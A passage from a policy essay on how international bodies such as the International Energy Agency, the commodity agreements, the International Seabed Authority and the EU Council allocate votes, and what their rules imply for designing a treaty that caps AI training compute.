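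Intelsat offers only limited support for this argument. The United States chose to share its satellites without substantial pressure from other countries, mostly because it wanted to win them over in the Cold War. The United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, so they now have more bargaining power. But they could also use that power to hold out for better terms, and Forethought notes that the Intelsat talks went quickly partly because the Europeans were in a weak position.

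Bostrom's plan requires less, since American companies already sell shares to foreigners. The difficult part is convincing investors that the government would never take over a company that had become vital to national security. Bostrom suggests treaties, public promises and data centres in several countries to make a takeover harder. A future government could still break the promises, and he accepts that AI companies may be more tempting takeover targets than arms manufacturers. He also expects rivals such as China to continue their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency. Bostrom offers the plan for comparison with others and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

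### Running a project and regulating others

Allocating votes by investment makes sense when members are deciding how to spend their own money. An outvoted member of Intelsat might have to help pay for a satellite it did not want, but it could withdraw with three months' notice once it had settled its debts. A compute cap would instead restrict companies that the other members do not own.

Intelsat tried to limit what its members did on their own through its first treaty, which aimed for a single global system and left no room for regional ones. Members relaxed this restriction in the 1973 agreement, which set out a procedure for creating separate systems, and they then built such systems. Even with votes based on investment and use, states would not give up their own satellites once they could afford them. Intelsat kept operating for years with lower prices and fewer customers, but a compute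 cap would be harder to maintain alongside rival projects.

Under Intelsat's 1973 rules, a country that used the satellites more got more votes. This incentive suited an organisation that wanted customers, but it would not suit one that limited compute.

Forethought's project would both build AI and regulate it. Its members would need permission to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP, and other countries would have to obey the same limit to stay in good standing. The project could adjust the limit as AI changed. Enforcing the rules is a major decision, which the United States could block, so the other members could never use a vote to punish it for training a model in secret. The United States could punish a small country with modest support from other members. It would need no support if it held two thirds of the votes and the treaty did not also require a headcount of founders.

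Barring members from voting on their own compliance would remove this advantage, but also much of the plan's appeal to the United States. A compromise might let the United States keep its majority in votes on the project's budget and contracts but give it no vote on whether it had broken the training limit.

Under Bostrom's plan, shareholders would own the companies and governments would make the rules, possibly within an international agreement. This separates ownership from rule-making more clearly, which seems better because investing in an AI company does not give anyone a good claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. The plan leaves open how governments should vote on the agreement.

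## Votes by consumption: oil and commodity agreements as models for compute rules

Most countries that would have to obey a compute rule don't make AI chips and have to buy them. American companies design most of these chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced ones, using some machines that only ASML makes. Oil-importing countries were in a similar position in the 1970s, and buyers of coffee, cocoa and tin had depended on a small group of producers for much longer. In each case governments set up an organisation with weighted votes. These organisations are closer precedents for a compute rule than the IMF or Intelsat, because they dealt with how much of a scarce good members could sell or use.

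### Oil consumption and the International Energy Agency

In February 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, the US government invited the main oil-importing countries to a conference in Washington. Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) that November. France and Norway attended the conference but did not sign the founding treaty, according to a note in its 1975 reprint, *Agreement on an International Energy Program*. The French government disliked the idea of an American-led bloc of consumers, and Norway expected to export a great deal of oil. France joined in 1992.

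Members of the International Energy Agency agreed to keep emergency stocks, cut consumption during a shortage and share oil with one another. Each has three general votes, and they divide another 100 votes roughly in proportion to their oil consumption. *La Agencia Internacional de Energía*, a Spanish article on the agency's founding, suggested that this example might help to spread weighted voting to other organisations, but new organisations with weighted votes became rarer soon afterwards.

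An ordinary decision needs 60 percent of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast, according to the February 2022 treaty text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legal database. Every member has three general votes, so the second requirement means that half of the members voting must be in favor.

| | 1974 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members with votes | 16 | 30 |
| American votes | 51 of 148 (34%) | 45 of 190 (24%) |
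| Votes needed | 89 | 114 |
| Votes held by everyone else | 97 | 145 |
| Votes needed to block | 60 | 77 |

The United States could never decide anything alone or block an ordinary decision alone. In 1974 it needed only one large ally to block one, such as Britain with nine votes. Under the 2022 weights it needs at least three, for example Japan (17), Germany (10) and Spain (5). The headcount protects the smaller members, because the nine members with the most votes hold exactly 114, which would otherwise be enough to decide everything. Under the headcount rule, they need six more members if everyone votes.

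The weights have not kept up with oil consumption. South Korea uses more oil than Germany but has one consumption vote to Germany's seven. Sweden uses about a tenth as much as South Korea and has two. The treaty requires members to review the weights every year, but any change must be unanimous, so a country that would lose votes can block it. Members have had little reason to fight over this, since the Governing Board nearly always decides by consensus. A compute body that copied the unanimity rule could end up with equally outdated weights, and its members would probably care more about the mismatch.

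### The IEA formula applied to compute

Suppose a compute body gave each member three general votes and divided another 100 votes among members according to their compute, with the United States receiving 75 of them. The US share of the total vote would depend heavily on how many countries joined.

| Members | All votes | Votes needed (60%) | Votes held by everyone except the United States | Can the others decide without it? |
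|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 148 | 89 | 70 | No |
| 31 | 193 | 116 | 115 | No |
| 32 | 196 | 118 | 118 | Yes, if unanimous |
| 193 | 679 | 408 | 601 | Yes |

In a small body the United States would have a veto, which it would lose when the thirty-second member joined. It has no veto at the IEA because its share of oil consumption is much lower than its share of compute. In a body of 193 members, 150 countries with no data centres would have 450 votes, enough to pass both tests and impose a cap on everyone else. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the general votes as a percentage of the total, as the IMF does with its basic votes, instead of adding three votes for each new member.

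The IEA's emergency rules may be more useful to a compute treaty than its voting weights. If the group's oil supply falls by 7 percent, emergency measures begin unless members vote to stop them. Stopping them takes 60 percent of the combined votes and 68 general votes, so at least 23 of the 30 members must agree. When only one member runs short, the others can refuse to help only with 81 general votes, or 27 members, and oil consumption does not count. Four small consumers, such as Luxembourg, Estonia, Ireland and New Zealand, could therefore block a refusal and require the United States to share its oil.

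A compute treaty could use the same device. The limit on training runs might fall automatically every year, or after a serious accident, unless a large majority voted to keep it unchanged. Members who wanted to delay a stricter limit would then have to find the votes, rather than those who wanted to impose one.

The IEA's founders also limited what a majority could do. A majority can apply obligations already in the treaty, but most new ones need unanimity. The treaty set a stock requirement of 60 days' imports and a later increase to 90 days, and left only the date of the increase to a special majority. A compute treaty could similarly list several FLOP limits in advance and let members vote on when to move from one to the next. This would avoid much of the argument over whether a lower limit was an adjustment or a new obligation.

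It is hard to say how well the IEA's rules would work under pressure, because members have never used the full system for sharing oil, though they have released stocks together several times, for example in 1991 and 2022. Keeping stocks is also in each member's own interest, whereas a country that obeys a compute cap may fall behind one that does not.

### A thousand votes for each side

The IEA's members were all consumers, but agreements on tin from 1956, coffee from 1962 and cocoa from 1972 brought producers and consumers into the same organisation. Exporting countries shared 1,000 votes and importing countries shared another 1,000, both divided largely by volume of trade. A decision needed a majority on each side, and important ones usually needed two thirds on each, so even large coffee exporters such as Brazil and Colombia could not outvote the importers.

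UNCTAD's *Preparation of a successor agreement to the International Cocoa Agreement, 2001* (2010), a draft from the conference that negotiated the current cocoa agreement, shows how the calculation works. Each exporter gets five basic votes, and the exporters divide the rest according to their average exports over three years. With n exporters, one whose share of exports is s therefore has

5 + (1,000 − 5n) × s

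votes. If there are 20 exporters, a country with 10 percent of exports has 95 votes and one with 40 percent has 365. A country with 45 percent would have 410, but no ordinary member may hold more than 400, so the other exporters would divide the last ten.

The limit of 400 votes stops one exporter from deciding for its whole side, but an exporter at the limit still has a veto when members cannot reach consensus. They then hold a "special vote", which needs two thirds of the votes cast on each side, and the other exporters have only 600 of the 1,000. A limit of 333 would have removed the veto. The European Union votes as a single member and is exempt from the limit, so it can have even more power among the importers.

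If a proposal fails because three or fewer exporters or three or fewer importers opposed it, the members vote again within 48 hours. In the meantime, the others can try to persuade a large country that is blocking the proposal, or offer it a concession. If it still refuses, the proposal fails.

The cocoa agreement also recalculates votes every year from published trade statistics, without negotiation. The IMF has never managed to adopt an automatic formula like this. It probably helps that the cocoa organisation no longer tries to control prices, so losing a vote matters little to a government. Trade in cocoa is also much easier to measure than compute.

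### Tin in 1985 and coffee in 1989

The International Tin Council kept tin above a minimum price by limiting its members' exports and buying surplus metal. From 1981 it left the minimum unchanged while demand fell, partly because drinks companies were switching to aluminium cans. Members cut their exports heavily, but Brazil, which had not joined, more than tripled its production in five years, and China also sold more. The council borrowed to buy the surplus and ran out of money on 24 October 1985.

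The International Tin Council owed banks and metal brokers about £900 million, and the London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for more than three years. The member governments denied responsibility for the debts, and the British courts agreed. The creditors eventually settled for £182.5 million. The cocoa draft forbids its council to borrow and limits each member's liability to its contributions, apparently in response to the tin council's debts.

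Under the coffee agreement, each exporting country had a quota, and importing members enforced it by turning away coffee without the right certificates. Both sides had a reason to belong to the same organisation, since exporters on their own would have struggled to stop one another from exceeding their quotas. But exporters could sell as much as they liked to countries outside the agreement, often at about half the price. American buyers resented paying more than buyers in Eastern Europe, and some of the cheap coffee ended up back in members' markets.

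By the late 1980s consumers wanted more of the mild coffee that Central America produced. Exporters there, with American support, asked for larger quotas, but Brazil would not accept a smaller one. In July 1989 the members suspended the quotas because they could not agree on new ones, and the price of coffee fell by about half within months.

| Possible cause | Tin | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Price policy | The minimum price was too high for too long | High prices made sales outside the agreement attractive |
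| Non-members | Brazil and China supplied what members held back | Buyers outside the agreement paid much less |
| Voting rule | Producers could resist a lower minimum price | Exporters with large quotas could resist new ones |

The tin council would probably have failed under any voting rule that kept the price so high. If consumers alone had set the price, they might have lowered it in time, but producers would have had little reason to stay. Requiring majorities of both producers and consumers delayed a correction but did not create the problem.

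Voting rules mattered more for coffee, because the old quotas stayed in place whenever members failed to agree on new ones. If all the votes had been counted together, the United States and Central America might have outvoted Brazil. But Brazil was the world's largest exporter and could have left and sold its whole crop freely, so the voting rule gave it a veto that it more or less had already.

The coffee and cocoa organisations still exist, mainly to collect statistics and support farming projects. Members have kept the two-sided votes long after giving up the export quotas, so the survival of a voting rule is weak evidence that it can support a binding limit. Tin is the more worrying case for compute because, if members of a treaty limited their training runs, a country outside it could fill the gap much as Brazil did with tin, perhaps with chips it had learned to make itself.

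### Who would decide under proposed compute treaties

Proposals to regulate compute usually give precise FLOP thresholds but leave the voting rules vague. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals, with suggested thresholds for regulation of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, and DeepSeek-R1 would be above all but the highest. Nearly everyone agrees that the threshold should change as algorithms improve, so whoever can change it would control much of what a treaty does.

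| Proposal | Who decides | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2023) | A board of states, technical experts and civil society | Lists options without choosing one |
| MAGIC consortium (2023) | Member states | None given |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | A yearly meeting of member states reviews the limit | Scholefield and colleagues mention none |
| Conditional AI safety treaty (2025) | National AI safety institutes | None given |
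| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | The United States and China at first | Consensus, with a veto for each |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) discusses voting more than most papers do. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met international standards. Certified countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them chips. Trager and colleagues accept that some states may need extra influence before they will join, even if that is less fair. They mention permanent seats, votes weighted by GDP, and consensus, which in practice tends to favour powerful states.

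The option they develop furthest comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its board reserves places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the outgoing board judges which countries qualify. If an AI board did this, it could replace a country that fell behind without a treaty amendment, which the UN Security Council would need to replace a permanent member. But the countries making the judgement might be the ones that stood to lose their seats.

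Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to train the most advanced AI models. Membership would be open to every country, and the benefits would be shared fairly. Members would restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out. But the proposal contains no voting rule, so it leaves open whether the United States or a majority of small states would control the most powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues also explicitly leave aside political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing the ban on training elsewhere, which is reasonable for a short paper.

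A companion proposal has the same gap. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) promise that MAGIC would bring democratic oversight of dangerous AI, and say that innovation would resume once world leaders and experts had found it safe. That description could fit one vote per country, votes by population or an agreement between two presidents, which would produce very different decisions.

Scholefield and colleagues would give the decisions to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and judge whether a model posed an unacceptable risk. If it did, governments would have to pause its development. This might keep the decision closer to the evidence. But the institutes could disagree, and the proposal does not include a way to settle disagreements. Most countries also have no such institute. Scholefield and colleagues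 list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and cite research that identified five Chinese counterparts. A treaty would have to specify which of the five could represent China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require consensus for anything the executive council initiates and let each council member veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The council could invite other countries to join its debates, but not to vote. Only council members would pay for the regular budget.

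The United States and China would also control individual training runs. To train a model with 10^23 FLOP, a French company would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre, and either inspector could refuse. France would have to accept this in return for everyone else being subject to the same control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that economically and militarily powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, and do not say which of them might win a council seat.

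Their draft also handles disagreement in the opposite way from the IEA. As in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the head of the technical body can cut the FLOP limit in an emergency, but the cut lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The limit therefore goes back up if the United States and China disagree. A safer rule for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would keep the lower limit until both countries agreed to raise it. But both governments might refuse that rule because it would give the head of the technical body much more power.

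Forethought's 2026 plan sets specific shares and thresholds, but mainly for investors in a joint project. A treaty regulating everyone's compute would still need to specify how chip users and makers would vote.

### Export controls and Pax Silica

At present, governments that control parts of the chip supply chain decide who may buy chips, and the buyers have no vote. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on equipment in 2023.

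In January 2025 the American government went further and sorted the whole world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China, Russia and others could buy practically none. This was a stratified system in which only the United States had a say over the strata. A new administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it, and the countries in the middle group had no say in that decision either.

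Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, asks why a country would defer to an international agency when it and a few allies can write export controls themselves. He thinks political feasibility is probably a bigger obstacle to such an agency than money. He estimates that an organisation enforcing AI standards might cost $50 million to $500 million a year, little compared with what AI companies spend on data centres.

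Part of the answer is that export controls restrain only other countries. The United States can use them to slow down China, but they don't assure China that American companies will stop training larger models, so they give China no reason to stop training its own. If American officials came to fear American training runs as well as Chinese ones, they would need an agreement with inspections. Until then, Curl's question has no good answer from Washington's point of view.

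Curl also suggests that an AI organisation could separate members' payments from their votes. The International Maritime Organization charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote whatever it pays. A compute body could charge countries by the size of their data centres and give each country one vote. This would avoid rewarding countries for building more data centres, but the United States would pay the most and still have only one vote.

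Membership in rival coalitions may now also affect access to chips. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Sytnik reports that Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026 and then became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose agreement permits membership in both. She also reports that the American government has drafted a warning that countries that join a competing Chinese system may lose their place in Pax Silica.

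This is a second-hand report in a Russian newspaper column, and Sytnik stresses that the warning is a draft and not an established procedure. It could still influence governments that have not yet chosen, because an equal vote in Shanghai would be less attractive to a country that might lose access to American chips by accepting it. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is still considering the Chinese invitation, while the United Arab Emirates has joined Pax Silica but not the Chinese organisation.

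If each side required exclusive membership, a single compute treaty would be harder to negotiate, because most governments would already depend on one side for chips or training. But negotiations might be simpler in one respect, since the United States and China could each bring a group of countries with them.

### A body of chip producers and chip users

The coffee and cocoa agreements suggest a different design for a compute body, in which chip producers and chip users each hold 1,000 votes and a decision needs a majority on both sides. Producers could enforce the rules by refusing to sell to countries that broke them, much as importers once turned away coffee without certificates. This would be easier to organise than it was for coffee because there are only a few producers of advanced chips.

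If the users divided their votes in proportion to compute, the cocoa agreement's limit of 400 votes would greatly change the result. The next table leaves out basic votes and divides the American votes above the limit among the other users, also in proportion to compute.

| User | Share of compute | Votes without a limit | Votes with a limit of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 750 | 400 |
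| China | 15% | 150 | 360 |
| European Union | 5% | 50 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 5% | 50 | 120 |

China's votes would more than double even though it had no more chips. If decisions needed two thirds of the votes on each side, the United States and China could each block them alone. With a simple majority, China could outvote the United States by 600 to 400 if the European Union and everyone else supported it, so the United States would probably insist on the two-thirds rule or no limit.

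Dividing the producers' votes would be harder. A tonne of cocoa is much the same wherever it comes from, but several countries contribute to each chip. If votes followed exports of finished chips, Taiwan would lead, and the United States might not count as a producer because it imports so many of the chips its own companies design. If votes followed revenue, Nvidia's sales would put the United States far ahead. The Netherlands would come well behind on either measure, even though nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines.

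Taiwan raises a further problem, because China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities, but this would leave the largest manufacturer of advanced chips without a vote. The World Trade Organization is a better precedent, because Taiwan joined it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", with China's acceptance, and has the rights of a full member.

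Several countries would belong on both sides.

| Country | As a producer | As a user |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips and makes much of the equipment | Has by far the most compute |
| China | Makes its own chips, mostly less advanced | Has the second most |
| Japan and South Korea | Supply materials, equipment and memory | Have growing AI industries |
| Taiwan | Manufactures most advanced chips | Has a small share |
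| Netherlands | Makes essential machines | Has a small share |
| United Arab Emirates | Makes none | Is building large data centres |
| More than 150 countries | Make none | Have no AI data centres |

The United States would be powerful on both sides of a compute body, so a second majority would restrain it much less than one restrained Brazil. The cocoa agreement puts each country on one side only, and the negotiators of a compute agreement could likewise make each country choose a side. If the United States chose to be a user, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have most of the producers' votes. But all four depend on the United States for their security, so they might vote with it anyway.

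The countries in the last row would have no votes, apart from any basic ones, although an accident could harm their people too. Coffee growers and coffee drinkers disagreed about the price, so requiring the consent of both tended to produce a compromise. But chip producers want to sell more chips and users want to buy them, so a cap would cost both sides money. Neither side would represent the people the cap was meant to protect unless their governments put safety before their chip industries.

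Adding the IEA's headcount as a third test would let the countries without chips, voting together, stop the producers and users from loosening a cap, but they still could not impose one.

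## Chambers and double majorities among states

A body that requires separate consent from chip producers, chip users or countries with no chips can avoid much of the argument over how many votes each member deserves. A proposal then needs enough support in every chamber, or under every method of counting votes.

Requiring a majority in each chamber can protect both a powerful minority of states and a weak majority. States with most of the compute can have their own chamber, so the other states can't overrule them by number alone. States with no compute can also have a chamber, so they still have influence when other votes are weighted by wealth or chips.

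Each extra voting requirement gives some members another way to block a decision. If three chambers each support 70 percent of proposals, independently of one another, only 0.7³, or 34 percent, pass all three. With five chambers, the share falls to 17 percent. It would be lower still if the chambers had opposed interests, but it can be much higher if negotiators draft proposals with every chamber in mind.

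A milder version gives each group a fixed share of the votes but no veto. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, describes how the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN lender for rural projects, gave 600 votes to each of three groups: developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. Any two groups could outvote the third on a simple majority. Such groupings can become outdated, as weights can. The fund gave up the equal thirds in the 1990s, when the oil exporters were paying much less than a third of the money, and tied new votes to contributions.

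### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has the most elaborate chambers. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it its powers. The United States refused to sign the convention and complained, as Wolfrum cites, that the Authority did not give a proportionate voice to the nations its decisions would affect most. The United States also objected to compulsory transfers of mining technology and to a review conference that could later change the rules by a three-quarters vote.

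In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules to remove these objections, and the UN General Assembly adopted the new agreement with the stated aim of universal participation. The chambers were a concession to the United States and partly an American idea, since the Nixon administration had proposed something similar in 1970.

The Authority's Council has 36 members, from five groups:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
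|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | Consumers |
| B | 4 | States among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Investors |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals, including at least two developing countries | Exporters |
| D | 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | Developing countries |
| E | 18 | States chosen for regional balance | Developing countries, if they qualify; otherwise none |

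The annex to the agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), requires the Council to seek consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Forethought describes this as requiring all four blocs to vote in favour, which would be stricter, because under the annex a chamber split two against two does not block a decision.

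If all 36 members vote, 24 can carry a decision as long as their opponents are spread across the chambers. But 33 are not enough if the other three are all in the consumers' chamber, all in the investors' or all in the exporters'. Developing countries need about eleven votes to block a decision through their own chamber, according to a message from the American president to the Senate that Wolfrum cites. The developed countries in group E have no chamber, so they can block a decision only as part of the 13 votes needed to prevent a two-thirds majority.

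One seat in group A belongs to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force in 1994, if it wants the seat. This describes the United States without naming it. Wolfrum compares the seat to a permanent seat on the Security Council, because the United States would keep it even if another economy became larger. But the seat carries no veto, and the United States would need the support of two of the group's other three consumer states to block a decision.

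The same chambers have the opposite effect when a company applies to explore or mine. If the Authority's expert commission recommends the plan, the Council has to approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does nothing for 60 days, the plan normally goes through. Two investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members oppose. Investors can use their chamber to block both new regulations and the refusal of a plan, because if the Council fails to decide, a proposed regulation is not adopted but a recommended plan is normally approved.

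The chambers have no role in the most important decisions. The Council can adopt or amend the rules for commercial mining, or recommend how to share the profits, only by consensus, so any one of the 36 members can hold up a decision. A committee then tries to reconcile the objector with the others, but if it fails, the matter does not go to a vote.

Even sorting states into groups was difficult. Consumers qualify for group A if they account for more than 2 percent of world consumption or net imports. Wolfrum points out that the 2 percent could apply to any one mineral or to an average across all of them. A chamber for states with more than 2 percent of the world's compute would revive the argument over how to count a country's chips.

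### Why the United States stayed out

The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998. The Senate's foreign relations committee endorsed the treaty in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators announced that they opposed it, exactly enough to block the two-thirds majority it needed. The main complaints were about American sovereignty and paying royalties to an international body.

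Forethought's tentative explanation that the Authority's lack of weighted voting kept the United States out looks doubtful. Presidents of both parties had accepted the chambers and asked the Senate to approve the treaty. Weighted votes might have won over a few senators, but probably not those who opposed any international authority over the seabed.

Outside the Convention, the United States regulates seabed mining under its own 1980 law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under that law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues them, published a rule in January 2026 that lets a company apply for exploration and commercial mining permits at the same time. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian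 firm, applied the day after the rule was published for permits covering 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific.

Others followed. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, counted at least seven companies and about a dozen applications since April 2025. The Authority has contracts covering 1.23 million square kilometres in the main Pacific mining zone. Companies hold or have applied for American rights to about half as much there, and some of the areas overlap. NOAA holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, provided that miners show reasonable regard for other states. In November 2026 The Metals Company expected a decision on its permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups had already sued NOAA over an earlier step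 in the process, as the Center for Biological Diversity reported in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that unilateral mining would violate international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In July 2025, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company was still honouring the exploration contracts its subsidiaries held through Nauru and Tonga. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the subsidiaries responded by taking the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

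On 18 July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the Authority to give the two subsidiaries due process, including the information they had asked for (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case*, 2026). Two days later the Authority's Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. Many governments insisted that the extension settled nothing about the inquiry. Greenpeace pointed out that the tribunal had not ordered an extension and warned Council members that a lack of consequences would look like permission. But the Council had limited discretion, because the 1994 annex obliges it to extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but has been delayed by circumstances beyond its control.

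At the same session, members unanimously supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the international seabed. This does not bind the United States, which attends as a non-voting observer. But members may still be able to make mining harder for an American permit holder by acting against the shipping firms, suppliers and buyers it would need in their countries.

The Metals Company kept its contracts with the International Seabed Authority while it applied for an American permit covering some of the same seabed. A compute treaty could face the same problem with better-equipped companies. A company with subsidiaries in several countries could train small models under the treaty's rules and large ones outside them, and no arrangement of chambers would prevent this unless members also controlled the chips.

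### The ozone fund and the Global Environment Facility

Separate majorities were also part of a more successful bargain, in which rich countries needed to win over developing ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India, whose use of the chemicals was growing, would not join without help paying to replace them, so the parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Donors had wanted the World Bank to control the money, while developing countries wanted an equal say.

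They settled on an executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. When all 14 vote, any five members can block a decision, and so can four from the same group.

The Montreal Protocol also applies this double majority to its limits on chemicals, which are a closer precedent for a compute cap than the fund is. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. The original 1987 text required the support of two thirds of the parties, together responsible for at least half of the group's consumption of the chemicals. The 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries.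 Governments therefore tried a test much like one based on shares of compute, and dropped it when they needed the cooperation of countries that consumed little at the time but could consume a great deal later.

The Global Environment Facility, which funds projects on climate, wildlife and pollution, still counted financial contributions in its voting after governments reorganised it in 1994. Developing countries had objected to the World Bank's control of the pilot scheme, which began in 1991. According to Wolfrum, the facility's council has 18 seats for countries that receive money and 14 for those that do not. The recipients' seats are divided by region (six for Africa, for example), while donors group themselves according to how much they pay.

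A formal vote needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of donors responsible for 60 percent of contributions. Either recipients or donors can easily block a decision, recipients through their number and donors through their share of contributions. No single donor has given anywhere near 40 percent of contributions, so none can block a decision alone.

Neither the Multilateral Fund's committee nor the Global Environment Facility's council seems ever to have settled a dispute by formal vote under these rules. The rules may work so well that votes are unnecessary, because members can see who could block a proposal and change it beforehand. Or the rules may hardly matter, because donors decide every three or four years how much to pay in, and a donor that dislikes a body's decisions can pay less next time. The absence of votes fits both explanations, but it does show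 that two groups with the power to block each other can run a fund for three decades. A compute body would differ from these funds in that its members would be giving something up rather than dividing money.

### Countries and people in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers adopt EU law, votes by double majority. A proposal from the European Commission passes if at least 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it. States with more than 35 percent of the population can block a proposal, but only if there are at least four of them. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

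The requirement for a fourth state matters because Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population. In November 2023 those three governments opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act, but they could not have blocked the law without a fourth state. In February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed the Act, including rules for such models. The 13 smallest states can also block a proposal, although they have only about a tenth of the EU's population, because if they all oppose it, only 14 states are left to support it, one fewer than required.

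Until 2014 the Council used the weights in the Treaty of Nice, which gave Germany 29 votes and Poland 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. France, Italy and Britain also had 29, largely because France would not accept fewer than Germany. A proposal needed about 74 percent of the votes and a majority of states, and any government could ask for a check that the states in favour represented at least 62 percent of the population.

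These weights strongly favoured Spain and Poland, whose refusal to give them up helped wreck a summit on a European constitution in December 2003. Spain gave way after a change of government the next year. Poland held out longer, asking for votes based on the square root of population, and in 2007 accepted a delay to the new rule instead. The new rule started in 2014, but until March 2017 any government could still ask for a vote under the old one.

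The change ended the bargaining over each country's weight, but governments still disagree about who should be able to block a decision. Those that fall short of a blocking minority can still ask the Council to keep talking for a reasonable time. Since 2017, opponents representing about 19 percent of the population have been able to do this. Tax and most foreign policy decisions still require unanimity, which Germany and some others want to relax and several smaller countries want to keep.

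The Council's record also shows that a large majority does not ensure compliance. In September 2015 it voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, but they had only about 9 percent of the EU's population, so the decision passed comfortably. Hungary then took nobody, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia took fewer than 20 people each. Poland had voted in favour, but its new government refused to take anyone. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2017. It later ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the law, but the scheme had ended by then.

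These states shared a court and received large payments from a common budget. A compute body would have neither, at least at first, and would ask outvoted governments for something they might care about even more.

### Who could block a compute rule

If all 193 UN members joined a compute body that copied the EU's thresholds, a proposal would need the support of 107 states, so any 87 could block it. The 54 African states and the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean together make exactly 87. The second majority could be measured by population or by compute, of which the United States has around 75 percent and China 15.

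| What a proposal needs | Smallest groups that could block it |
|---|---|
| 55% of states and 65% of compute | The United States; any 87 states |
| The same, but blocking takes at least four states | The United States and any three others; any 87 states |
| 55% of states and 86% of compute | The United States; China; any 87 states |
| 55% of states and 65% of population | India, China and almost any third country; any 87 states |
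| 55% of states, 65% of compute and 65% of population | The United States; India, China and almost any third country; any 87 states |

If measures must win 65 percent of compute, only the United States can block one by its share of compute, since all other countries together hold only 25 percent. China would need 86 allies to block a measure in the count of states. It would presumably ask for a compute threshold of 86 percent, which would give each of the two countries a veto.

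Counting population would give the United States very little weight. Even if the whole EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia voted with it, the group would have only 33 states and about 13 percent of the world's people, and would lose on both states and population. India and China would have almost exactly 35 percent between them, so a small change in the figures could decide whether they needed a third country. No American government is likely to let such a vote decide a rule about American data centres.

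The four-state requirement looks like a good compromise, because the United States would need three allies to block a cap but could find them without much trouble. If it could not, the body would have passed a cap over the objection of the country with three quarters of the compute, and the United States might then leave the body.

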